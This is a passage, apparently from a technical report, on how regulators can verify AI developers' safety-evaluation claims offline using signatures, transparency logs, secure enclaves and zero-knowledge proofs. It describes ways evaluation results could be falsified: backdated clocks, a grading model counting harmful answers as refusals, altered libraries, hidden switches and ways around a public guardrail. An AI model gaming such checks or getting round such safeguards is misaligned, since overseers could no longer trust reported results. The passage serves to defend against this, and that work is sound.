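An expiry date limits how long a verifier can rely on an outdated claim. If the developer's claim expires after 90 days, nobody should accept it after November 19, but a verifier could still rely on it for 62 days after the withdrawal.

**Version numbers** prevent a return to an older claim once a newer one has been received. If the regulator's machine already has version 2, with its refusal rate of 93%, it can reject version 1 when someone submits it again. A machine that has never received version 2 can't detect from the version number alone that version 1 is outdated.

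Log snapshots can reveal that a claim is outdated. Staff download the complete log, perhaps every Monday, and carry it to the offline machine with the latest signed root. The machine recomputes the root from all the entries. If an entry is missing, the roots won't match. The machine then searches for newer statements from the same developer about the same subject. A withdrawal logged between the September 14 and September 21 snapshots would appear only in the later one.

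This is practical for a small log. A regulator's log with 50,000 entries of 2 KB each would take up 100 MB. A log with a billion entries would need 32 GB for the digests alone, and the verifier couldn't search digests for a withdrawal.

Snapshots help only if developers log their withdrawals. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that a signer who learns of a change in quality register a new statement under the same subject, but they warn that signers can register some statements and leave out others. The regulator should therefore require developers to log withdrawals as well as claims, under the same subject. It should also keep sending its own bulletin, which can include withdrawals that developers never logged.

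### The verifier's own clock

Expiry dates and age limits work only if the verifier knows today's date. An offline computer relies on its internal clock, which might gain or lose about 10 minutes a year. That hardly matters for a 90-day limit, but it does matter if a dead battery resets the clock to a date years ago or a person changes the date.

Suppose the real date is October 14 but the machine's clock reads September 14. A revocation list from September 13 appears to be one day old when it is 31 days old, so a key that the authority revoked on September 20 still passes. A claim that expired on October 8 also passes. A clock that is a month fast mostly makes the machine reject sound evidence, although the machine could also accept a certificate before its start date.

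A verifier whose clock is wrong can still check whether someone signed during the ten minutes a Sigstore certificate was valid, because this check compares the certificate with the trusted timestamp and doesn't need the current time.

The machine can catch some clock errors by itself. If it has verified a revocation list dated September 28, today can't be earlier than September 28. Its software should store the latest date from any trusted source and stop if the clock reads earlier than that. This check won't catch a clock that is behind by less than the time since the last import.

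Staff can check the clock more precisely with a challenge and a timestamp:

1. The offline machine displays a random number and starts a timer.
2. A member of staff copies the number to a connected computer and gets a trusted timestamp on it.
3. They carry the timestamp back, and the machine verifies it.

If the timestamp is from 14:10 and the timer shows 40 minutes, the current time is between 14:10 and 14:50, which is precise enough for any check measured in days. The IETF describes a similar combination for devices whose clocks are reliable but don't agree. The devices use a challenge to find the difference between their clocks, and can use ordinary timestamps from then on.

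The developer controls the clock at its own site and could set it back by a month to make an expired claim look current. Inspectors should compare the clock with their own watch when they start and finish, and enter the date into the checking software themselves if they can.

### Evidence that has to last for years

A court or investigator may need to check the August 2026 claim in 2036. By then the certificates will probably have expired, and someone may have stolen one of the keys. Chueayen points out that a stolen key casts doubt even on records made years before the theft.

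A trusted timestamp protects the developer's signature from this problem, but a thief could also steal the timestamp service's key. The archive therefore has to renew its timestamps before the service's certificate expires or its signing method becomes unsafe. Each new timestamp covers the claim, its signature and the old timestamp.

Suppose the archive renews the 2026 timestamp in 2030 with a different service, and a thief steals the first service's key in 2034. The thief can forge a timestamp dated 2026, but not the second service's 2030 timestamp covering it. A verifier in 2036 can accept the genuine claim because the 2030 timestamp shows that the claim existed before the theft. If the archive had missed the 2030 renewal, a new timestamp after the theft wouldn't help, because it would prove only that the claim existed by then.

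An archive can renew the timestamps on 4,096 claims together by building a hash tree over the claims and getting one new timestamp on the root. Each claim then needs a proof of only 12 digests, or 384 bytes.

Digests can weaken too. If researchers find a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 digest, a new timestamp over the old digest won't fix the problem. The archive has to compute new digests from the original files while SHA-256 is still sound. In the invented example, that means keeping all 800 GB of weights or arranging for the developer to keep them.

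Chueayen warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the Ed25519 signatures that the draft uses, although SHA-256 digests would remain useful for detecting changes. An archive with a long retention period should plan to renew its timestamps, before such a computer is built, with a signature method designed to resist quantum attacks.

Besides the claim, the archive should keep the certificates, the trust roots and revocation lists from the time of the original check, and a working copy of the checking software.

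### Public logs and confidential claims

Public logging helps most when outsiders can read the entries. A researcher could notice that a developer had withdrawn three claims in a year, and the developer could spot a claim signed with its stolen key. But from a claim about an unreleased model, competitors would learn that the model exists, when testing ended and perhaps how well the model did.

Developers can log a digest instead of the whole claim. Birkholz and colleagues allow this for statements that are too large or too sensitive to send to the log. Another IETF standard, RFC 9995, published on July 13, 2026, defines a format for signing the digest of a file stored elsewhere, according to the IETF slides. The regulator receives the full file on the drive, computes its digest and compares it with the one in the log.

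Some information still leaks. The timing and order of entries can reveal when a developer built and signed something. A receipt may also show the length of the log. In an example from Steele and colleagues, a log contains only breach notices, so each new receipt reveals how many breaches came before it. A log used only for one developer's withdrawals would have the same problem. A short, standard notice also needs an added random value, or outsiders could guess its contents from the digest.

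Hiding the contents also makes the log less useful. If an entry is only a digest with no readable subject, a verifier that holds the August claim can't find the September withdrawal, because it has no copy of the withdrawal notice to compare with the digest. Each entry therefore needs a label that connects it to earlier ones. A random case number would do this without naming the model, although outsiders could still see that two entries belonged to the same case.

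For confidential filings, a log run by the regulator seems the better choice. The regulator, developers and auditors could each read the entries relevant to them, while independent witnesses would sign and publish each new root. The witnesses would need only the roots and consistency proofs, not the claims. When a developer released the model, it could publish the full claim with its receipt, and anyone could check that the claim matched the entry logged months earlier.

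## Checking evaluation results backed by secure hardware or mathematical proof

Signatures and log receipts don't show that anyone ran the test. A developer could have written all 12,000 transcripts by hand.

A secure enclave can tie a result to the program that produced it, because the hardware signs a report listing the software that was running. A zero-knowledge proof can do much the same with mathematics alone. Enclaves are practical now, but the verifier has to trust the chip maker and consider who has physical access to the machine. Proofs avoid both problems, but they are still much too slow for a full test of a large model.

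### How an enclave reports on its software

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe where the trust begins. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. From there, a test inside an enclave runs roughly like this:

1. The chip computes a digest of the first piece of software before starting it. That software does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the test program.
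2. The test program creates a fresh pair of keys, and the private one never leaves the enclave. The developer and the evaluator use the public one to encrypt the model and the test requests.
3. The program runs the test and computes a digest of the result.
4. The chip signs the software digests together with the result's digest. The signed report is the hardware attestation.

In a common design, the chip folds the software digests into a running value held in a register:

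**new value = digest(old value + digest of the next layer)**

If someone loads an altered operating system, the register ends up with a different value, and nothing loaded afterwards can restore the correct one.

On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the report comes instead from the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the report has an optional field of up to 1,024 bytes for the test program's own data, enough for 32 digests of 32 bytes each.

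The safety claim would go in that field. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case had run the August test in an enclave. The program would load the 160 weight files, compute their root digest, run and grade the 12,000 requests, and write a short result file containing the root digest, the digests of the test code and transcripts, and the count of 11,760 refusals. The digest of that file would go into the report.

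The hardware signs whatever the program puts in the field. If the program let an operator type in a score, the chip would sign that score too. Trask and colleagues give another example, in which the enclave's software accepts remote logins and an administrator could use one to change the code after the chip has signed its digest. The report is therefore only as trustworthy as the program it identifies, and someone the verifier trusts must have read that program.

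A model's large weight files typically enter the enclave after it has started, so the start-up measurements don't cover them. The test program has to compute the files' digests itself and include them in the result.

### The offline check, in order

1. **Certificate chain.** Follow the certificates from the key that signed the report to the chip maker's root, which staff should have imported earlier. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a checklist from a security firm, advises getting the AWS root from a trusted source and checking its digest.
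2. **Revocation status.** Check that the chip maker hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. **Reference values.** Compare every software digest in the report with the expected one. For AWS, Trail of Bits recommends checking the registers numbered 1 and 2 as well as register 0, and warns that the report doesn't cover the metadata in the enclave's image file. The verifier can get the expected values for the test program by rebuilding it from its source code.
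4. **Minimum firmware version.** Reject the report if the chip's built-in software is older than a version the verifier chose in advance. Trask and colleagues explain that AMD's and Intel's chips tie the version to the signing key, so a machine can't pass off old firmware as new.
5. **Challenge.** If the regulator sent a random number before the test, look for it in the report.
6. **Digest of the result.** Recompute the digest from the result file on the drive and compare it with the one in the report.

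If only the last step fails, the report may be genuine but belong to a different run.

Large models run on GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and each GPU needs its own report. Intel (2026) warns that a GPU isn't a complete enclave by itself. The enclave on the main processor has to establish trust in the GPU and control the encrypted link between them. A verifier should therefore run the six steps on the main processor's report and on each GPU's report, and require every report to contain the same challenge.

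### What staff have to fetch beforehand

The amount of material depends on the hardware maker. In the table below, the 24 hours for NVIDIA comes from a sample in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. For Intel, the 2027 dates come from a sample report the company published, and the 30 days comes from its article about grace periods for updates. The AMD entry relies on *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide by the security vendor Anjuna. The three hours for AWS comes from AWS News' *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2023).

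| Maker | What to fetch, besides the root certificate | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (GPUs) | Signed status of each certificate; reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware | Status: 24 hours. Certificates behind the reference values: until October and December 2027 |
| Intel (processors) | Chip certificates; revocation lists; data on current firmware versions and on Intel's own reporting software | Commonly 30 days for the verification data. Chip certificates last much longer |
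| AMD (processors) | Chip certificate; intermediate certificate; revocation list for the product line | Revocation list: until the "next update" date printed in it |
| AWS (cloud enclaves) | Nothing; the other certificates come with the report | Root: 30 years. Certificate that signs the report: 3 hours |

The verifier can safely accept certificates from the developer's drive, because a forger can't make one that chains to the chip maker's root. Data on whether those certificates have been revoked should come from somewhere else, for the same reason that any other revocation list should.

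#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's hardware is the hardest to check offline. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the company's "local" verifier compares the values locally but still calls two NVIDIA online services. One supplies the reference values, which NVIDIA generates when it builds each driver and firmware version. The other reports whether a certificate is still valid. Intel's documentation confirms that using a local verifier removes only the call to NVIDIA's remote checking service. In an ordinary sealed laboratory, the local verifier would fail as soon as it tried to fetch either kind of data.

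NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, a cache that customers run on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for air-gapped systems, which have no outside network connection, but access requires an agreement with the company. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* adds that users need a subscription and a service key, which the cache uses to log in to NVIDIA's services. The setup therefore appears to need a connected machine. Before signing anything, a regulator should ask NVIDIA whether staff can carry the cached data to the offline system on a disc and how old the data may be when they use it.

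Status responses expire quickly, so their age matters. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps a response no longer than its "next update" time, even if the user sets a longer period. With the 24-hour response in the sample, a courier who took three days would deliver the data two days after it expired.

#### Intel and AMD

Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes a procedure for isolated networks. Staff export the machines' identities to a file, carry it to a connected computer, download the matching certificates and verification data, and carry those back to a cache on the isolated network. To refresh only the short-lived data, they submit an empty list of machines, which avoids collecting the chip certificates again.

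Intel's verification data is valid for 30 days, which leaves room for abuse. After Intel announces a security flaw, it publishes new data that marks the affected firmware as out of date, but the old data remains usable until it expires. Intel even suggests holding back the new data to give machine owners time to install the fix, which is sensible for a company updating thousands of servers. But a developer could do the same to make a vulnerable machine look sound for up to a month, so the regulator's staff should download fresh data right after any such announcement.

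To get the certificate for an AMD chip, staff need that chip's ID, so they must know in advance which chip they will be checking. AMD's download service cannot list the certificates it holds, according to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. Staff may also need a new certificate after a firmware update, and AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) has a section on fetching these early. In Anjuna's design, the certificates are sent with the report, and the verifier keeps the revocation list. The software refuses any list that has expired or has a lower number than the one already stored. Lists also have a default maximum age of 24 hours, but an offline user can switch off this limit and use a list until it expires.

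#### AWS

AWS requires the least preparation but also gives the verifier the least information. AWS tells users to turn off revocation-list checking when they validate a report. It relies instead on the signing certificate's short life, as Sigstore does. If AWS discovered that someone had misused its signing system, an offline verifier would have to find out another way, such as from the regulator's bulletin.

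### Reports that outlive their certificates

All of these periods suit a report that someone checks soon after the hardware makes it. In the invented case, the test finishes on August 21 and the regulator opens the drive on October 5. By then, an AWS signing certificate would have been out of date for more than six weeks. An NVIDIA status response from the day of the test would have been out of date for 44 days, and Intel data fetched that day would have been out of date for 15 days.

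AWS tells verifiers to check that the current date falls within every certificate's validity period. An offline verifier who follows that instruction will reject every report that comes by courier. The verifier can instead check that the certificates were valid on the date of the test, but this requires proof of that date. The time in the AWS report isn't enough, because someone who stole the signing key could backdate a report after the certificate expired. The evaluator should therefore get a trusted timestamp on the report within the certificate's three-hour validity period and save that day's certificate status data with it.

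The verifier also needs current data, because the chip maker may have learned of a flaw since August. Suppose Intel announces on September 10 that a firmware flaw lets an intruder alter what an enclave computes. The August report would still pass every check against data from August 21, but someone, possibly one of the developer's own engineers, may have known about the flaw before Intel announced it. The regulator should ask for a new run on repaired hardware instead of accepting the old result or calling it a forgery.

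### A benchmark run inside an enclave

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version of such a test at the University of Cambridge. They wanted an auditor to be able to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to its developer.

In this protocol, an enclave starts from a published software image and produces a hardware attestation containing its new public key. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation, then encrypt their contributions so that only that enclave can read them. The enclave runs the auditor's code against the model in a sandbox, which keeps either side's code from interfering with the rest of the software. It then releases one overall score, with a hardware attestation covering the digests of the model, test code, questions and score. A transparency log publishes this second attestation.

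Another stage lets customers confirm that they are using the audited model. A regulator can't determine this from the files on a drive. The enclave that serves the model stops if the weights don't match the digest of the audited version, and it attaches a hardware attestation to each reply. This works only for customers whose requests go to such an enclave.

The researchers used an AWS enclave to run 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: general-knowledge questions, a summarising task, and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages for testing whether a model produces toxic replies. The enclave couldn't use a GPU, so they chose a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and stored each weight in 4 bits.

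| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times, but that figure matches the comparison between an ordinary processor with no enclave ($2.61) and the GPU ($0.12). The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor.

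If the answers in the invented case averaged 300 tokens, the small Llama model would take about 23 days to generate 12,000 of them in this enclave, at a cost of $209. On the GPU, it would take 5 hours and cost $4.32. The invented model's weights take up 800 GB, so they wouldn't fit in the enclave.

Most of the delay comes from running without a GPU. Adding the enclave to the same number of cores reduced the speed by only about 10%, and the price doubled because the setup needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with enclave-capable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues are more optimistic, citing an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% extra computation. At either level, the overhead would be a minor objection.

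Model size is a harder problem. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs. According to Intel's 2026 documentation, one request can cover up to eight, but eight of the 80 GB GPUs in Google's test described below would hold only 640 GB. That is too little for the invented model, which would need GPUs with more memory or several machines joined by a protected link.

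The paper acknowledges that the published protocols also leave out key rotation and replay prevention (stopping someone from passing off an old attestation as new). A regulator that adopted the design would have to specify both, starting with a challenge in every report.

Relying on the single score would also be risky, because an enclave running the faulty grader in the invented case would have signed the wrong 98%. The program should output the transcripts as well, encrypted for the regulator, and include their digest in the report so that someone can regrade them.

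The protocol also lets a developer shrink its model inside an enclave. The hardware attestation then shows that a named program made the small model from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues think a test of the small model could therefore stand in for a test of the large one. Their results are a reason for caution, because the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit model answered 58.9%, although the two also had different context sizes.

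### Gemini and the sealed questions

Trask and colleagues applied the idea to a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. The questions, which no model had processed before, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

MLCommons and Google each had a reason to want the enclave. If MLCommons had sent its questions through Google's ordinary service, Google would have been able to read them and might have trained on them. Google didn't want to hand over the model's weights.

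The test ran on one machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, supplied the program that coordinated the two sides. In the general procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties ask for a signed digest of the enclave's software and check it.
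3. Each uploads its code and its secret files. They can hide parts of the code if the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Both approve the code, and the enclave runs it and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent evaluator, encrypted the questions, decrypted the outputs, and used its own staff to evaluate those outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

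The paper reports that the arrangement worked, but it gives no benchmark scores for either test and doesn't report how safely Gemini answered. Most of its authors come from the organisations that took part, including Google, so an outside check of the setup would be welcome.

The test had three acknowledged gaps. First, Google judged it too much work to rewrite the model's software using only open-source parts, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all of the code that handled its questions. Second, outsiders can read the enclave operating system's source code, but they can't rebuild the individual versions and reproduce their digests, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Third, the test relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report.

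The third gap would matter most to an offline verifier. Someone checking a similar report in a sealed room would have to rely on Google's signature for a test of Google's own model, whereas the full design would let them check the chip maker's signature directly. The first gap means unseen code could have copied the questions, though it would have needed a way to get them out of the enclave.

Progress since 2024 is still considerable. An earlier trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and a five-row sample of questions. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review rather than the computing overhead.

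### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use an enclave to show that a particular open-source guardrail was running when an agent produced an answer.

The guardrail sits in a wrapper program that all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads its private agent inside. When a user asks for proof, the enclave returns a hardware attestation containing digests of the wrapper and the answer. The user can check both offline against the public source code.

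That check took 5.1 milliseconds. The researchers also tried three kinds of tampering, and the check caught every attempt:

- They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times.
- They changed a random byte of the attestation 100 times.
- They changed the answer 100 times.

The protection slowed the system down by 25% to 38%, depending on the task. The introduction gives an average of 34%, which matches the two measurements on ToxicChat, but all four measurements average 30%. Producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second.

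None of this makes the guardrail any good at its job. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3, the content filter, scored 0.56 on unsafe content by a measure called F1, which combines two rates. The filter caught 54% of the unsafe cases (its recall), and 59% of the cases it flagged were really unsafe (its precision):

**F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56**

Out of 100 unsafe messages, the guardrail would catch 54 and miss 46, while raising about 38 false alarms. A user could therefore have a valid proof that the guardrail ran and still be reading one of the 46 it missed. A dishonest developer can also practise getting around the guardrail, because its code has to be public. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

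The test setup had two further limits for a verifier. The enclave called the AI models through outside services, so the attestation could show which service the wrapper was built to call but not which weights produced the answer. In the version for chat users, the attestation covered the answer but not the question, so someone could present an answer such as "No, that isn't safe" under a question the agent never received. For a safety test, the digest has to cover both the question and the answer.

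### When the developer owns the machine

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantees depend on one assumption, that the company running the computer and the company that made the chip won't work together against the user. This is plausible when a developer rents a machine from an unrelated cloud provider. It is weaker in the Gemini test, where Google developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that signed the report. When a developer runs the test on its own premises, an inspector has even less reason to accept the assumption.

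Sources disagree about whether these protections withstand attackers with physical access to the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues consider such attackers and rely on memory encryption to stop them. Trask and colleagues likewise argue that someone who inspected the memory couldn't read its contents. But researchers with physical access have defeated protections of this kind. Intel and AMD have generally replied that their products aren't designed to prevent such attacks.

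That reply is reasonable for most cloud customers, who worry about intruders on the network and dishonest administrators. It doesn't help a regulator much, because the developer has the machine, plenty of time and a reason to want a particular result. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a report naming any software and any score. That report would pass all six steps of the offline check, unless the chip maker had found out and revoked the certificate.

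Supporters of enclaves can fairly answer that an enclave should be compared with having no enclave, rather than with a perfect defence. One employee can rewrite transcripts in an afternoon if there is no enclave. To falsify a result produced in an enclave, the developer would need specialists, equipment and several people to keep quiet, and a later test might still contradict the result. The enclave also prevents honest mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of a model, which are probably more common than fraud.

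How much weight the report deserves therefore depends on where the machine is, and a regulator can do something about that:

- **Use a neutral building.** The machine could stand in a data centre that neither the developer nor the regulator controls. Both can then inspect it, and neither is alone with it.
- **Use the regulator's laboratory.** The weights arrive encrypted and open only inside the enclave. This reverses the problem, since the developer now has to worry about the regulator's staff. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* covers a similar arrangement for proprietary models on machines their developers don't run, and it allows a local cache of status data in place of a connection to NVIDIA.
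- **Register the chips.** Reports can identify the individual processor or GPU. If inspectors record those identities and seal the machine before the test, a key stolen from some other chip is useless.
- **Run the test on two makers' hardware.** Schnabl and colleagues point out that a forger would then have to defeat both. The drawback is that defeating either one is enough to leak the model or the questions.

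The neutral building seems the best of these options when a major decision depends on the result. If the machine has to stay with the developer, the regulator should register the chips and treat the report as good evidence that no accident or outsider altered the result, but not as independent evidence that the developer didn't.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation produced a stated result without revealing all of its inputs. For a safety test, the developer would prove that a model with a particular digest gave a particular set of answers, while keeping the weights secret.

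1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a value that works like a digest and fixes them without revealing them.
2. Software turns the model's calculation into a long list of equations, all of which hold only if every step is right.
3. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy the equations.
4. The verifier checks the proof using a public verification key, the commitment, the requests and the answers.

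A mathematical proof doesn't rely on a chip maker, so the verifier needs no chip certificates, firmware versions or status data. Even if the developer owned the computer that produced the proof and had tampered with it in every possible way, a false result would still fail the check.

#### Why checking takes less work than computing

A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. There is an old shortcut for checking such a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that these two matrices multiply to give the third:

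```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]        [43 50]
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to squeeze each matrix into a single column:

- Multiplying B by (1, 2) gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that gives (63, 143).
- Multiplying C by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes.

If the developer changes the 50 to 51, the last step gives (63, 145) and the claim fails. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while this check takes 300 million.

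The developer must not know the random numbers in advance. A developer who expected 1 and 2 could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49), and the check would still give 143. If the verifier draws the numbers from an enormous range after seeing C, the developer has a negligible chance of passing the check with a wrong C.

Real proof systems apply related methods to the whole calculation and add a way to hide the weights. They can also work without back-and-forth messages. The developer's software computes the "random" numbers from a digest of everything it has already committed to, so the developer can't choose them to suit a false answer. The whole proof then fits in a file that a courier can carry.

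The verifier still has to import one thing it can trust, the verification key. If the key was made for a different test, the developer could prove the wrong thing, so the key should reach the machine separately from the drive, as a trust root does. In some proof systems, the people who create the key also produce a secret that they must destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

#### What it costs

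Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. Schnabl and colleagues say their approach is orders of magnitude faster than a system by Tobin South and colleagues that produces such proofs for AI models. Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive compared with enclaves. Both teams were promoting enclaves, but the gap they describe is too wide for bias to explain much of it.

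If "orders of magnitude" means a hundred times slower than the Cambridge enclave, proving one 300-token answer from the small Llama model would take about four and a half hours. Proving all 12,000 answers would take just over six years on one machine, and the invented model is about 50 times larger if it stores each weight in 16 bits. A developer could divide the work among many machines but would have to pay for all of them.

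Proving a random sample would take much less computation. Suppose the model failed to refuse 960 of the 12,000 requests, and the developer rewrote 720 of those answers as refusals to report a 98% refusal rate. The developer must commit to all 12,000 answers before the regulator chooses 75 at random for it to prove. Each choice has a 6% chance of hitting a rewritten answer, so the chance that the sample contains none is 0.94^75, or about 1%. At four and a half hours each, the 75 proofs would take two weeks on one machine. This seems the most realistic use of the technique for now, at least with small models.

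Even a proof that took little computing power would leave some of the test uncovered. Many proof systems round the model's numbers to make the equations manageable, so the proof may be about a slightly different model from the one on sale. If a second AI model grades the answers, the developer has to prove that model's calculations too. If people do the grading, as AVERI's staff did for Gemini, there is no calculation to prove, so the verifier has to rely on a signed statement from whoever read the answers.

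## Relying on software and files supplied by the developer

Every check described so far, from a signature to a zero-knowledge proof, ends with a program on the verifier's machine displaying a result. If the developer supplied that program, the verifier has only the developer's word that the result is correct.

A regulator may be tempted to accept the developer's software, because a large model is awkward to run and the developer already has programs that run it. Suppose the drive in the invented case has a "tools" folder containing the software for running the model, the program that grades the answers and a script that checks the signatures. The regulator's staff could run the script and get a pass within hours.

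| What the developer supplies | What a false or faulty version could hide | Independent substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Verification program | A bad signature, a missing file or an extra one | A standard tool that the verifier got elsewhere |
| Container image (a program packed with its libraries and settings) | An altered library underneath honest test code | An image that the verifier builds from its own copies of the parts |
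| Model loader (the program that reads the weights and runs the model) | Different weights, or an extra filter that blocks hazardous requests | A public loader, if one supports the model |
| Test code | Skipped requests, or requests repeated until the model refuses | The evaluator's own code, or the developer's code after someone has read and rebuilt it |
| Grading model (an AI model that classifies the answers) | Harmful answers counted as refusals | A model from another company, with people reading a sample |
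| Reference values | Altered software on the approved list | Digests that the verifier computes from its own build |
| The computer | Any of the above, and a wrong clock | The verifier's own machine, or one picked at random from several |

The signed statement in the invented case includes a digest of the test code, but not of the libraries that the code calls. The developer could leave the test code unchanged and alter a text-matching library so that "Sure, here are the steps" counts as a refusal. The statement should therefore also include a digest of the container image, which contains those libraries.

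Some substitutes are much harder to obtain than others. A program that checks a manifest is small enough for the regulator to commission two from different programmers, run both and investigate any difference in their results. But a loader for an unreleased model may exist only inside the developer's company. In the Gemini test, AVERI accepted some of Google's code without being able to inspect it, and a regulator may sometimes have to do the same.

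### Bringing in tools

The program that checks a package must not come from that package. Neither should its libraries, its settings or the link for downloading it, since a forger can write a helpful instruction file that points to a lookalike website. A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Get the tool from a source that the developer doesn't control. Download it as an ordinary member of the public would, so that nobody can prepare a special copy for the regulator.
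2. Get the tool's digest through a second channel and compare all 64 characters, as with a trust root.
3. Install the tool on a clean machine, meaning one that staff set up from known discs and that has never opened a developer's files.
4. Run it on one sound evidence package and on several copies that staff have deliberately altered.
5. Save an image of the machine in that state, and restore it after each package.

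*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) recommends buying inspection equipment anonymously where possible, so that an adversary can't alter it first. Nuclear inspectors call this a "blind buy". The advice extends to compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a computer can run.

Each altered copy in step 4 should have a single fault, such as a flipped bit in a weight file, an unlisted file, an expired certificate, or a genuine signature taken from another claim. Testing the sound package also matters, because a broken tool that rejects everything would reject all the altered copies too.

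These tests find mistakes more reliably than they find sabotage. Tolk warns that performance testing won't detect a "hidden switch", which makes equipment behave correctly during tests and give altered results in real use.

An experiment with a radiation detector shows how such a switch might work, and one way to catch it. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) connected a gamma-ray detector to a small computer and then attacked their own equipment. They replaced functions in a widely used Python library while the program was running, so the program's source code, and therefore its digest, didn't change. The malicious code duplicated a random 10% of the gamma-ray counts, but only between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the inspection. A country could then remove 10% of the material from a weapon and still pass the inspection.

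To detect this, the inspector makes 100 measurements with randomly chosen settings, including the time on the computer's clock, before handing over the equipment. When it comes back, the inspector repeats the measurements and compares the results. None of the differences crossed the alarm threshold on the untampered system, but 38 did on the tampered one, because some of the random clock times fell between 2 and 3 p.m. A second attack, which reacted to an unexpected number of counts, set off the alarm in 70 of 100 measurements.

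A verifier can also use this method on a signature checker, where comparison is easier because the same input should always give the same output. But the method works only if the random inputs trigger the malicious behaviour. Vavrek and colleagues point out that malicious code could activate only in the presence of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which their caesium test source does not imitate. Similarly, a checker that accepts forgeries only from one named developer would pass every test that used made-up names. The test packages should therefore include altered copies of real filings, and staff should vary the machine's clock.

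### Rebuilding a program from its source

Reading the source code is a better way to find a hidden switch, provided the program on the machine was built from that code. Few people can follow the machine instructions in a compiled program. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders added code on the company's build server, leaving its source code unchanged, and customers in government and industry installed the altered updates.

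With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same file. Suppose the developer publishes the source of its model loader, and the regulator, an outside evaluator and a university each compile it. If all three get the same digest but the loader on the drive has a different one, the drive's copy wasn't built from that source in the agreed way. Without reproducible builds, the digests could differ even if everyone, including the developer, had compiled the same source honestly.

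The differences come from incidental details. A compiler may write the current time or the name of its working folder into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes how much work it takes to remove all of these differences. Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of packages, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that people couldn't reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining packages are probably the hardest to make reproducible.

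Matching digests don't show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it. They also don't rule out the possibility that everyone used the same altered compiler. Ken Thompson made this problem famous in a 1984 lecture. An altered compiler could insert a back door whenever it compiled a certain program, and could insert the code that does this whenever it compiled a new compiler. The source code of both would show no sign of the tampering.

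David Wheeler's remedy uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler from its published source.
2. Use the result to build the suspect compiler again from the same source.
3. Compare this with what the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source.

If the compiler has no hidden back door and its builds are reproducible, the two files should be identical. A back door would make them differ, unless the second compiler had the same one.

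A regulator probably doesn't need to go this far for every tool. It seems worthwhile for the signature checker, which determines whether each package is accepted, but excessive for a program that draws charts.

### Attestable Builds

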